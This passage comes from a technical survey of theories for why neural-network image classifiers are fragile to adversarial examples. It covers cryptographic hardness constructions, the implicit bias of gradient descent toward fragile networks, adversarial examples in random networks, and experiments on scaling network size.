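The linear bound strengthens the case that robust learning does not need exponential amounts of data, and it holds even with infinitely many candidate classifiers. It still requires a lot of data for large networks, whose VC dimension is generally at least on the order of their number of parameters. The method can also require a lot of computation. It is efficient only if robust empirical risk minimisation is efficient, and it may have to run that step many times. The number of runs depends on the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The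 two dimensions are equal for linear classifiers, but a class with VC dimension 10 can have a dual dimension of 2,047. Montasser proves that for some such classes, a learner with fewer runs than the dual dimension can fail however much data it has, whereas a vote among three runs is enough in ordinary learning.

Adversarial training outputs one network from a fixed architecture, so it resembles the proper learners that can fail. A vote among several networks belongs to a richer class than any one of them. In these examples, learning fails partly because of the learning rule and partly because the rule is restricted to a class that is too small, so the two kinds of explanation overlap.

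### Predictions and the main open question

Bubeck and colleagues' hard task leads to different predictions from the other explanations. Larger networks should not help, because the lower bound applies to SQ algorithms whatever classifier they output. More data should not help at any feasible scale, and neither should better versions of gradient descent or stronger attacks during training. Information about the hidden structure should help a great deal, because a learner given the hidden directions could learn a robust classifier from the same data with little computation.

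If adversarial examples came from too little capacity or data, robust accuracy should rise as networks or datasets grow. If they came from the implicit bias of gradient descent, a different efficient algorithm might learn a robust classifier with the same network and data.

Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that limited computation could make adversarial examples unavoidable, not as proof that it causes them in image classifiers. They regard whether the hardness extends to natural distributions as the most important open question. Proving that it does would first require defining a natural distribution, and there is no agreed mathematical description of the distribution of photographs.

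## Hardness from cryptography and what it says about natural data

The lower bound for statistical queries does not cover algorithms that work with individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues therefore used cryptography to build another task that is hard for every efficient algorithm, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption is true.

### Generators and trapdoors

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one. The seed determines every bit of the output, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the output from a series of coin tosses. Some generators also have a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the difference easy to detect.

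Bubeck and colleagues use the 1986 Blum–Blum–Shub generator. It works with remainders after division by a number N, the product of two large secret primes. The seed encodes a starting remainder that is a square, meaning that some whole number multiplied by itself leaves that remainder. The generator repeatedly takes square roots and outputs one bit for each root, 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. The full output is the seed followed by these bits.

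Suppose N is 77, or 7 × 11, and the starting number is 9. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 77: 3, 25, 52 and 74. Only 25 is a square, so the generator uses it. By the same rule, the next two roots are 16 and 4. The output is the seed for 9, followed by 1, 0, 0.

Anyone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can repeat this calculation and check the bits, so the factors are the trapdoor. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to check the bits efficiently without them. Formally, this relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can reliably recognise squares without the factors of N.

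### The trapdoor task

One class consists of generator outputs and the other of random strings of the same length. As in the statistical query task, an extra bit at the front reveals the class, so a classifier that reads that bit makes no errors on ordinary inputs.

A robust classifier exists because generator outputs are rare. Suppose the seeds have 500 bits and the outputs have 1,000. There are at most 2^500 outputs among 2^1000 strings. At most 2^469 strings differ from a given output in 100 bits or fewer, so the chance that a random string is this close to any output is at most 2^−31, less than one in a billion. A classifier can ignore the first bit and check whether the rest differs from some output in at most 50 bits. An adversary who flips up to 50 bits almost never changes the classifier's answer.

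Flipping a fixed share of d bits moves the input an ℓ2 distance proportional to √d. Two strings of d bits are at most √d apart, so a classifier that tolerates these flips is as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. But the check may require searching all 2^500 seeds.

An adversary can set the first bit to 0 on every input. A learner then has to tell generator outputs from random strings, and doing noticeably better than chance would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption. Degwekar and colleagues describe the generator in the opposite direction, starting from the last root and squaring repeatedly, which does not require the factors. A learner who knows N could therefore make its own examples of both classes, so training examples do not help much. With unlimited computation, however, a modest number of examples would be enough, on the order of the number of bits in the trapdoor.

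### The flaw and its repair

In the 2018 preprint that introduced this task, Bubeck and colleagues stated that it has an efficient classifier that is robust to perturbations of order √d. They supported this by noting that the rarity of outputs makes a robust classifier possible and the trapdoor makes an efficient one possible. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed that the robust classifier and the efficient one are different.

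The trapdoor classifier works only if the seed is intact. In the small example, flipping one binary digit turns the starting number 9 into 25. The roots of 25 are 16, 4 and 9, which give the bits 0, 0, 1 instead of 1, 0, 0, so the classifier wrongly labels a generator output as a random string. Flipping later bits does less harm, because an output would still match far more than half of the bits the classifier computes.

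The classifier can try to undo the damage by testing every set of bits that might have been flipped. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of flips, but the exponent grows with the number of flips. A string of 1,000 bits has 1,000 possible single flips and about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. According to Degwekar and colleagues, it is a long-standing open question in computational number theory whether the factors of N help without the one number that the generator reveals in full. If they don't, the original task has no efficient classifier that is robust to large perturbations. It would then belong to World 2, where robust classifiers exist but are too slow, and would not show that learning is the obstacle.

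An error-correcting code solves the problem here too. Each input contains an encoded version of the string, which the trapdoor classifier decodes before running its check. The classifier therefore withstands changes to a constant fraction of the bits. The code doesn't make the task easier to learn, because any learner could encode and decode without a secret. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and adopt this repair in the 2019 version of their paper.

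### A task from any one-way function

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. The existence of such functions is the minimal assumption of cryptography, and Degwekar and colleagues show that it is enough to produce a task that is hard to learn robustly. From any one-way function, cryptographers can construct a pseudorandom function F, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string x. Anyone who knows its short key k can compute F quickly. To everyone else its values look like coin tosses, however many of them they have already seen. The two classes are

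class 0: ( 0, Encode(x, F(x)) )  
class 1: ( 1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x)) )

This is the same design as the earlier task that only a slow classifier can solve robustly, except that F replaces the function that no efficient classifier can compute. A classifier with the key built in is therefore both fast and robust, tolerating m/8 changes in a code of m bits. A learner without the key has to predict F at a string it has almost certainly never seen.

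The learner is short of computation rather than data. A 256-bit key gives 2^256 candidate classifiers, and the earlier argument for finite lists implies that about 3,500 examples per class are enough to identify one with an adversarial loss of at most 5 per cent. But the only obvious way to use those examples is to try the keys one by one.

Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that F is just as hard to predict on unaltered inputs, so, as in the statistical query task, the difficulty does not come from the perturbations.

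### A task whose data a learner can imitate

Another of their constructions adds a trapdoor to the earlier linear-code task, which has no giveaway bit. Class 0 again consists of the strings that satisfy certain parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones in some set of positions. Class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Here the strings have 8n bits and there are 2n checks. A learner can use linear algebra to recover the checks from training examples, and can even generate new examples of both classes.

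These checks are fragile because each covers about half the positions, so a single flipped bit changes the result of about half of them. The trapdoor is a set of n hidden checks that follow from the others but cover very few positions. For n = 10,000, the inputs have 80,000 bits, each hidden check covers 31 positions, and with near certainty no position appears in more than 31 of the hidden checks. In an unaltered input, every hidden check covers an even number of ones if the class is 0 and an odd number if it is 1, because flipping all 31 bits changes the parity. An adversary who flips 100 bits can change at most 3,100 of the 10,000 results, so a majority vote still gives the right class. In general, this classifier tolerates about √n flips, which is of order √m for inputs of m bits.

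The designer hides each of these checks by adding a random combination of ordinary checks to it. To find them, a learner would have to solve learning parity with noise, the problem of distinguishing a random combination of known strings, with a few bits flipped, from a string of coin tosses. The fastest known algorithms for this problem take time 2^(cn/log n) for some constant c. If no efficient algorithm exists, an adversary can make the two classes look the same to every efficient learner by flipping just 31 random bits of each input.

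The tolerance of √n flips is small. At this size it is 100 of 80,000 bits, whereas a code that tolerates m/8 changes would allow 10,000. A related construction uses integers modulo a large number q instead of bits. Its efficient classifier tolerates a change of up to q/(4m) in every coordinate at once, which is closer to an ℓ∞ attack on pixels.

In the parity task, unlike the task built from F, a learner can know the distribution of each class completely, well enough to produce new examples, and still do no better than chance under attack. As in the earlier version, however, the adversary uses random noise, which image classifiers tolerate well.

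### From hard learning back to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that one-way functions must exist if three conditions hold. First, the data are easy to generate. Second, some classifier is right on at least 90 per cent of each class under every allowed perturbation. Third, a single efficient adversary can perturb the inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right at most 60 per cent of the time.

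After the adversary perturbs the examples, the robust classifier can still tell the two classes apart, so their perturbed distributions overlap very little. No efficient algorithm can tell them apart, since a learner could otherwise use that algorithm as its classifier. The function that takes a class and the random choices behind an example, and returns the perturbed example, is easy to compute. Inverting it would usually reveal the class, which no efficient algorithm can do. This is roughly how the one-way function arises, although the full proof needs more steps.

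If learners can also generate new examples, as in the parity task, the result resembles public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can read it. To encrypt a bit, the sender draws an example from class 0 or class 1, depending on the bit, and applies the adversary's perturbation. Only someone with the robust classifier can recover the bit. But the recipient would need to create the task and its robust classifier together, which may not be possible when the task comes from nature.

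"Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results" calls the converse a win-win result. Either we can learn robust classifiers efficiently, or the tasks on which we fail give us new cryptographic tools.

### Do photographs hide cryptography?

Degwekar and colleagues write that it would be very surprising if natural tasks such as classifying images gave rise to public-key cryptography, or even to one-way functions. They therefore suggest the optimistic interpretation that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, and researchers just haven't discovered the right algorithm. Image classification would then belong to World 5.

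The theorem alone doesn't establish this conclusion. Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, so a task that implies their existence is consistent with what they believe. The conclusion also depends on the intuition that natural photographs don't contain hidden cryptographic keys. This is plausible, because the constructed tasks relied on a designer who chose the key at random and removed every usable trace of it. The robustness of human vision adds little support, because it isn't evidence that a robust classifier is easy to learn.

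Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Their definition of a hard task requires one efficient adversary that defeats every efficient learner. Their own tasks meet this condition, since the adversary only has to erase a bit or add random noise. The usual attacks on image networks instead use the gradients of the network under attack. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether a hard task would still imply one-way functions if the adversary could query each classifier before choosing a perturbation. Robust image classification could therefore be intractable in this weaker sense without producing any cryptography.

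The two kinds of adversary are partly connected. Degwekar and colleagues note that, for every time limit T, attacks tailored to individual classifiers can be combined into a single adversary that defeats all classifiers running within T, but this adversary needs more time than T. Obtaining one-way functions would require a fixed polynomial-time adversary that also defeats learners that run longer than it does.

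Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, work out how much extra computation such an attacker needs. They prove that every classification task learnable within a suitable budget has either a single attack that works against all defenders who have roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands all attackers who have roughly the square root of the defender's resources. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means that for each such task, either an attacker or a defender with 10¹² units of computation can beat every opponent with fewer than a million.

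This makes a universal adversary seem less exotic, but the setting differs from that of image attacks. The attacker sends a batch of arbitrary inputs instead of slightly altered ones, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. The guarantees are also modest. In one version, there is either an attack that causes errors on at least 10 per cent of inputs or a defence. The defence either keeps the error rate under attack to 25 per cent or flags attacked inputs at a rate that may differ from the normal one by as little as 0.005 percentage points. For generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues show under cryptographic assumptions that both the attack and the defence can fail when the gap in resources is somewhat less than quadratic.

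The optimistic interpretation also assumes that polynomial-time algorithms are practical. An algorithm whose running time grows as d^10 counts as efficient, but for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image it would take about 7 × 10³⁴ steps, or more than two billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. If the best algorithm for robust image classification were this slow, the task would yield no cryptography and would count as World 5, yet nobody could train the classifier. The converse is therefore evidence against an exponential barrier in natural data but not against a polynomial one, which could explain the fragility of today's networks just as well.

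### Attackers with limited computation

In all of these tasks, limited computation hurts the learner. It can also hurt the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct tasks on which adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

Their main tool is the digital signature. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but forging one without the private key is computationally infeasible. Garg and colleagues start with any task that has an accurate but fragile classifier h. They attach to each input x a short signature of x and the public key. The new classifier applies h if the signature is valid and otherwise reports tampering without giving a label. An attacker who changes x cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for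 the changed input.

Each input has its own pair of keys, so the learner needs no information beyond the examples. But an attacker could replace the public key with one of its own and sign anything. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

Suppose a signature has 500 bits, the code tolerates 10,000 changes, and changing 20 bits of x is enough to fool h. An attacker with unlimited time can change those 20 bits, search for a matching signature, and swap it in, making at most 520 changes in total. An efficient attacker fails even with 10,000 changes, except on inputs that h already gets wrong. Applying the same method to the hard tasks of Bubeck and Degwekar and their colleagues produces tasks for which every efficiently learned classifier is fragile against attackers with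 unlimited time, but some classifier resists all efficient attackers.

Some classifiers cannot just report tampering. A car, for example, has to react to a traffic sign even if the sign may have been altered. Garg and colleagues therefore give another construction, in which the label is whether the signature is valid. Inputs of class 1 contain n copies of a valid signature, inputs of class 0 contain n copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can neither spoil all n copies within its limit on changes to the input nor forge a valid signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy in every input of class 0, which raises the adversarial loss to 50 per cent.

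Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If attackers with unlimited computing power succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones against some learner, and the data are easy to generate, then one can efficiently generate puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. To make such a puzzle, one trains a classifier, draws a test input and asks for a small perturbation that fools the classifier. Because some inputs may have no such perturbation, the proof combines many of these questions into one puzzle. They leave open whether one-way functions must also exist.

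Both constructions change the data, since ordinary photographs do not come with signatures. Whether a classifier for unmodified images can get similar protection is also an open question. Garg and colleagues point out that some defences, including adversarial training, seem to resist attacks, while certificates guarantee less robustness because they have to hold against attackers with unlimited computation. They suggest certificates that cover only efficient attackers, which might prove more robustness for existing defences. Ordinarily trained image networks have little robustness to certify, because a few steps of gradient ascent are usually enough to find an adversarial example.

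## How gradient descent selects fragile networks

On some tasks built from cryptography, a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm finds it. On some much simpler tasks, gradient descent settles on a fragile network even though a small robust network exists and a simple algorithm finds a robust classifier from the same data. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and a training algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to pick one kind of solution among them. Researchers mostly study implicit bias to explain why gradient descent picks networks that do well on new data, but the same bias can favour networks that small perturbations fool.

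### Large margins and short distances

The best-understood implicit bias concerns margins. If a network predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of its output f(x), its margin on a training example with label y is y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), keeps falling as the margin grows, so the parameters keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying every parameter by 10 multiplies the output by 100 but leaves its sign unchanged, so the predictions depend only on the direction of θ, the vector of all parameters.

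Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where this direction ends up. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, θ converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Such a point, called a KKT point, meets the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be the best solution. Reaching a margin of 1 with the smallest parameters is equivalent to reaching the largest margin with parameters of a fixed size, so this bias is called margin maximisation in parameter space.

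For a linear classifier f(x) = w · x, the bias helps robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, so the shortest w that keeps every margin at 1 or more also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. With a hidden layer, minimizing ‖θ‖² need not maximize this distance, because ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, while how quickly the output changes near an input depends on which neurons are active there and whether their weights add up or cancel.

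### An example with sixteen clusters

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a small example to show that a larger margin can come with less robustness. In a version with clusters, the data lie around 16 centres in 100 dimensions. The centres are at right angles to one another and have length 10, and each class has eight of them. Let tⱼ be the inner product of the input with centre j, divided by 100. It equals 1 at centre j and 0 at every other centre. Three networks output the correct label at every centre:

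averaging: ReLU(sum of tⱼ over class +1) − ReLU(sum of tⱼ over class −1)  
separate neurons: sum of yⱼ · ReLU(tⱼ)  
separate neurons with thresholds: sum of yⱼ · ReLU(2tⱼ − 1)

| Network | Neurons | Smallest ‖θ‖² | Perturbation that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Separate neurons | 16 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Separate neurons with thresholds | 16 | 32.6 | 5.0 |

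To attack the averaging network at a centre of class +1, an adversary lowers all eight tⱼ of that class by 1/16 and raises all eight of the other class by 1/16. The positive sum falls from 1 to ½ and the negative sum rises from 0 to ½, so the output is zero. Each change moves the input by 0.625. The 16 changes are at right angles to each other, so their combined length is 0.625 × √16 = 2.5.

Giving each cluster its own neuron helps little by itself, because small contributions from the eight wrong clusters still add up. Thresholds remove these contributions by making each neuron output zero unless its tⱼ exceeds ½. The adversary then has to halve the input's own tⱼ, which takes a perturbation of length 5. But the thresholds require large bias terms, which account for most of the network's ‖θ‖². The measure that gradient flow lowers is about 29 times smaller for the averaging network.

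With k clusters, the averaging network withstands perturbations up to 10/√k, while the network with thresholds still withstands perturbations up to 5. The two are equally robust with four clusters, but with 100 clusters the averaging network withstands perturbations only up to 1.

### Training points that are nearly orthogonal

The comparison of ‖θ‖² shows what gradient flow favours, but not where it ends up. Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point is fragile under certain conditions on the training data. The m training points have length √d in d dimensions, both classes have a fair share of them, and

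m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

where p is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different points. A robust network exists for such data. It has one neuron with a threshold for each training point, and changing its answer at any of them takes a perturbation of order √d, comparable to the distance between the points.

The perturbation that defeats the trained network is a small multiple of the sum of all training points, each multiplied by its label:

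z = η · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ)

The perturbation z has length at most of order √(d/m). Subtracting it from any training point of class +1, or adding it to any training point of class −1, changes the network's prediction.

The proof uses the fact that each neuron's weights at a KKT point are a combination of training points. If the neuron raises the output, points of class +1 have coefficients of zero or more, and points of class −1 have coefficients of zero or less. The signs are reversed for a neuron that lowers the output. Since the training points are nearly at right angles to each other, subtracting z reduces the input to every neuron that raises the output and increases the input to every neuron that lowers it.

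Some neurons that lower the output may be inactive at x, so slightly increasing their input doesn't change the output. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero those inputs can be, so the first part of the perturbation is enough to raise them all to zero, where the neurons activate. The rest lowers the output from +1 to −1. A short perturbation is enough because these neurons must together be strong enough to produce −1 on the training points of class −1.

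The theorem holds for networks of any width and for any initial weights, as long as gradient flow reaches a low training loss. It also fits the observations that a single perturbation can fool a real network on many inputs and that perturbations made for one network often fool others. In the theorem, z depends only on the training set, so it works against every network that gradient flow could converge to.

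The theorem covers only small training sets. Two random points in 3,072 dimensions have a typical inner product of about 55, which limits the theorem to at most 18 training points. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found the same effect with far more points. They trained two-layer networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d up to 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's answer for every point whose margin was within 10 per cent of the smallest. These points made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. To get close to a KKT point, however, they trained far beyond normal practice, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

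### New inputs from the same clusters

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues concerns attacks on training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. With about k · (ln d)² training examples, the network at every KKT point classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Yet for each such network, a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) changes nearly all of these classifications. A two-layer network with at least k neurons can withstand any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

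The obstacles in the other explanations are absent here. The network can be arbitrarily wide, so it can have as many parameters as the law of robustness requires. The data and computation are also sufficient. If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule withstands perturbations of order √d using the same training set, whereas no known efficient algorithm achieves comparable robustness on the statistical query task. The bias towards large margins makes the network fragile on this task, but it also makes it accurate, because it prevents a very wide network from overfitting.

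The theorem's conditions are still demanding. If inputs lie at a distance of about 1 from their cluster's centre, the theorem applies to at most nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions. At the highest noise level it covers, even two clusters require more than a million dimensions.

### How neurons come to learn averages

Results about KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps. They use clusters with exactly orthogonal centres, start from very small random weights and train only the first layer. All the neurons that raise the output end up with nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of the centres of class +1. The neurons that lower the output also end up with nearly the same weights as each other, proportional to the sum of the centres of class −1. Apart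 from overall scale, this is the averaging network of the example.

Min and Vidal (2024) explain why this happens in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, so all training examples affect the gradient about equally. A neuron that raises the output then turns towards the sum of the class +1 examples that activate it, and away from any class −1 examples that do. Suppose its weights have a cosine of 0.6 with one centre of class +1 and 0.3 with another. The slope of a ReLU is 1 whenever it is active, so both centres pull on the neuron equally. It therefore turns towards their average and loses its initial lean towards the first.

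Min and Vidal change this by replacing the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, which raises the neuron's output to a power p and rescales it by the length of its weights. With p = 3, each centre's pull is proportional to the square of its cosine, or 0.36 and 0.09 in the example. The nearer centre now pulls four times as hard, so the neuron tends to turn towards it. Cubing also shrinks small values of tⱼ, so a tⱼ of 0.1 contributes only 0.001. In the example with 16 clusters, a network with one such neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of up to 7.1, half the distance between two centres.

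Min and Vidal prove that this network is robust but only conjecture that training finds it. They support the conjecture with a partial analysis of early training and with experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved the corresponding conjecture for ordinary ReLUs, that training finds the averaging network, in a slightly different setting. An ordinary ReLU network can also represent a robust solution to the cluster task, so the new activation matters because it changes which solution training finds.

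Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The networks with polynomial ReLUs were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their neurons had not learned individual digits, so the theory for clusters does not fully explain the gain.

### Finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues keep the ordinary ReLU but train the network to identify each input's cluster instead of its class, then add up the cluster probabilities within each class. With these labels, gradient descent gives each cluster its own neurons, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

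Finer labels do not guarantee a robust network. Li, Pan and colleagues construct another network that identifies the clusters with almost no loss. Each of its neurons combines one cluster centre with the sum of all the centres in its class, and the network is about as fragile as the averaging one. Finer labels therefore help only because the implicit bias of gradient descent favours the robust solution on the new task.

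The theorems require the dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is near 1, but the same pattern appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Li, Pan and colleagues also tested ResNet18, a standard convolutional architecture, on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. Networks trained on the ten original labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-group task than networks trained on the two group labels. The same was true for classifying MNIST digits as odd or even.

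This cannot fully explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are fragile, because they already train on all ten labels. If averaging is responsible, the network must be combining features within each class, such as the parts of an object. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture something similar and cite studies in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition more robust.

### Memorised label noise

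Training can also select a fragile solution by memorising wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that fitting mislabelled examples can severely damage robustness without lowering test accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all belong to the same class, but ten training examples at random positions have the wrong label. A classifier could fit these ten by giving the wrong answer only in an interval one millionth wide around each. Its standard loss would be 0.001 per cent. But an adversary who can shift an input by up to ε = 0.05 could reach one of these intervals from nearly two thirds of all inputs.

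The damage from label noise depends on new inputs being close to mislabelled examples, and on a high-dimensional sphere they almost never are. Label noise also isn't necessary for fragility, since the cluster tasks have none. It could still be a security risk, because someone could add wrong labels to a dataset to make models trained on it easy to attack without lowering their test accuracy.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* also attributes some fragility to the representations that networks learn. These often ignore certain changes to an image, such as a shift or a rotation, and some of these invariances can make a network more vulnerable, possibly because a network that ignores a large difference between two classes has to rely on smaller ones to tell them apart.

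### Networks that are fragile before training

Adversarial examples also exist in networks with random weights, before any training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider a network with k neurons

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ · ψ(wⱼ · x)

where ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and the weights wⱼ are random with a length of about 1. For an input of length √d, the neurons' contributions mostly cancel, leaving an output of order 1. The gradient also has a length of order 1. For smooth activations, the gradient changes only by about R/√d over a distance R, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the function is almost linear at distances well below √d. A single gradient step with a length of order 1 therefore changes the sign of the output. For an input with 3,072 coordinates,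 this is about 2 per cent of its length.

This supports the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are too linear, at least for untrained ones. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks, provided the number of neurons is somewhat larger than d but not exponential in d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) shows that the perturbation needed to fool a random two-layer network shrinks toward zero, relative to the input, as the network and its input dimension grow.

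Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extends these results using rotations. If the first layer is random in the usual way, rotating the input does not change the distribution of the network's outputs. If the activation function is also odd, so that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), negating the input negates the output. Half of all rotated versions of the input therefore give a positive output and half a negative one. By isoperimetry, nearly every version is close to one whose output has the opposite sign, whatever the later layers compute. Daniely proves a similar result for random ReLU networks with a fixed number of convolutional layers. The proofs show that adversarial examples exist, but not how to find them.

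Daniely's bound on the relative size of the perturbation shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of values at each position of the input. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, so the bound is uninformative for a network that convolves directly over pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) follows the two-layer proof more closely, showing that the gradient of a random network changes little within a ball around the input.

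### What remains for training to explain

If networks are fragile before training, ordinary training may fail to remove the fragility. Vardi and colleagues object that trained networks are not random, so they need not share the properties of random ones. Their own theorem applies to any initial weights. In the proof by Li, Pan and colleagues, the initial weights are too small to matter by the end of training, so the fragility must come from what the network learns.

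The results together suggest that training on clusters makes a network more robust than it was at the start. If d = 10,000 and k = 100, inputs have a length of about 100. Ignoring constants, a perturbation of length 1 fools the random network, it takes one of length 10 to fool the trained network, and the best possible network withstands perturbations of order 100. Training therefore makes the network ten times more robust but leaves it ten times less robust than the best possible one, and implicit bias has to account for this remaining gap.

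### Deeper networks

The proofs by Vardi, Frei, Li and their colleagues that trained networks are fragile all concern two-layer networks. Extending the margin-based approach to deeper networks requires showing that gradient descent still maximises a margin and that the networks it converges to are fragile.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes progress on the first step. Earlier results covered only homogeneous networks, in which scaling all parameters multiplies the output by a fixed power of the scale. Many modern networks are not homogeneous, for example because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Cai and colleagues prove that if such a network is close enough to homogeneous and its training loss is already small, gradient descent converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin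 problem. This result is about margins in parameter space and does not imply that the deep network is fragile. The fragility proofs for two-layer networks rely on each neuron's weights being a combination of training points, which is true only of the first layer in a deeper network.

Simple averaging may not fully explain why image networks are so fragile. At most d centres can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so an averaging network built on them withstands perturbations of about 1/√d of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 1.8 per cent, about 90 times the perturbation needed to fool Fawzi and colleagues' ordinarily trained network on its most fragile quarter of images. The comparison is rough because photographs are not orthogonal clusters, but such a large difference suggests that another mechanism also contributes.

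### Predictions

If implicit bias is the main cause of adversarial examples, widening a network or adding data with the same kind of labels should not make it robust under ordinary training. Changing how the network learns should help even if its size and the training images stay the same, whether through a different activation function, finer labels or a different training objective. Networks trained separately on the same data should also share adversarial perturbations, including some that work on most inputs.

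Adversarial training tests this explanation most directly, because it changes the objective but not the architecture. The gain that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 shows that the same architecture and data can produce a network without much of the fragility that ordinary training causes, as the explanation predicts. But the bias of ordinary training cannot explain why their adversarially trained network still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. Adversarial training may have a harmful bias of its own, or the remaining errors may come from too little capacity, data or computation.

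## Whether larger networks are more robust in practice

If image classifiers are fragile because they are too small, robust accuracy should rise when researchers enlarge a network and change nothing else. The clearest tests use adversarial training, because the bias of ordinary training can make a network of any size fragile.

### Widening networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its current form and also varied the size of the networks. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, about 13,000 parameters. They repeatedly doubled the size of every layer, roughly quadrupling the number of parameters each time. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. They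 trained each network on ordinary images, on images perturbed by the one-step fast gradient sign method, and on images perturbed by projected gradient descent. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8 brightness steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

When trained against projected gradient descent attacks, the small networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. A constant answer is right for about one image in ten under any attack, so it can do better than an accurate but fragile network, which can be wrong on every attacked image. Larger networks did learn to classify, and the larger they were, the lower their loss on the attacked training images. Mądry and colleagues conclude that robust classification takes significantly more capacity than ordinary classification. In their illustration, a straight line separates two sets of points, but only a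 winding boundary separates the squares that contain every allowed perturbation of those points.

The failure of the smallest networks does not prove that they were too simple. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and two filters are enough to round them:

5 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.6)

This function is 0 for every pixel value x up to 0.4 and 1 for every x from 0.6 upwards, so changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 doesn't affect the output. The smallest network has two filters in its first layer, and its other layers could probably classify the rounded digits much better than chance. If so, a fairly robust network of this size exists and adversarial training fails to find it.

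### The MNIST results and the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke compared these MNIST results with their law of robustness, which implies that a network needs about nd parameters to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions smoothly. They read the published curve as showing that robust test accuracy jumps from roughly 10 to 90 per cent at about 200,000 parameters, then rises slowly to about 95 per cent at 3 million.

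MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replace the input dimension d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150.

| Rule | Parameters needed for MNIST |
|---|---|
| One parameter per training example | 60,000 |
| Law of robustness, effective dimension 15 | 900,000 |
| Law of robustness, effective dimension 150 | 9 million |
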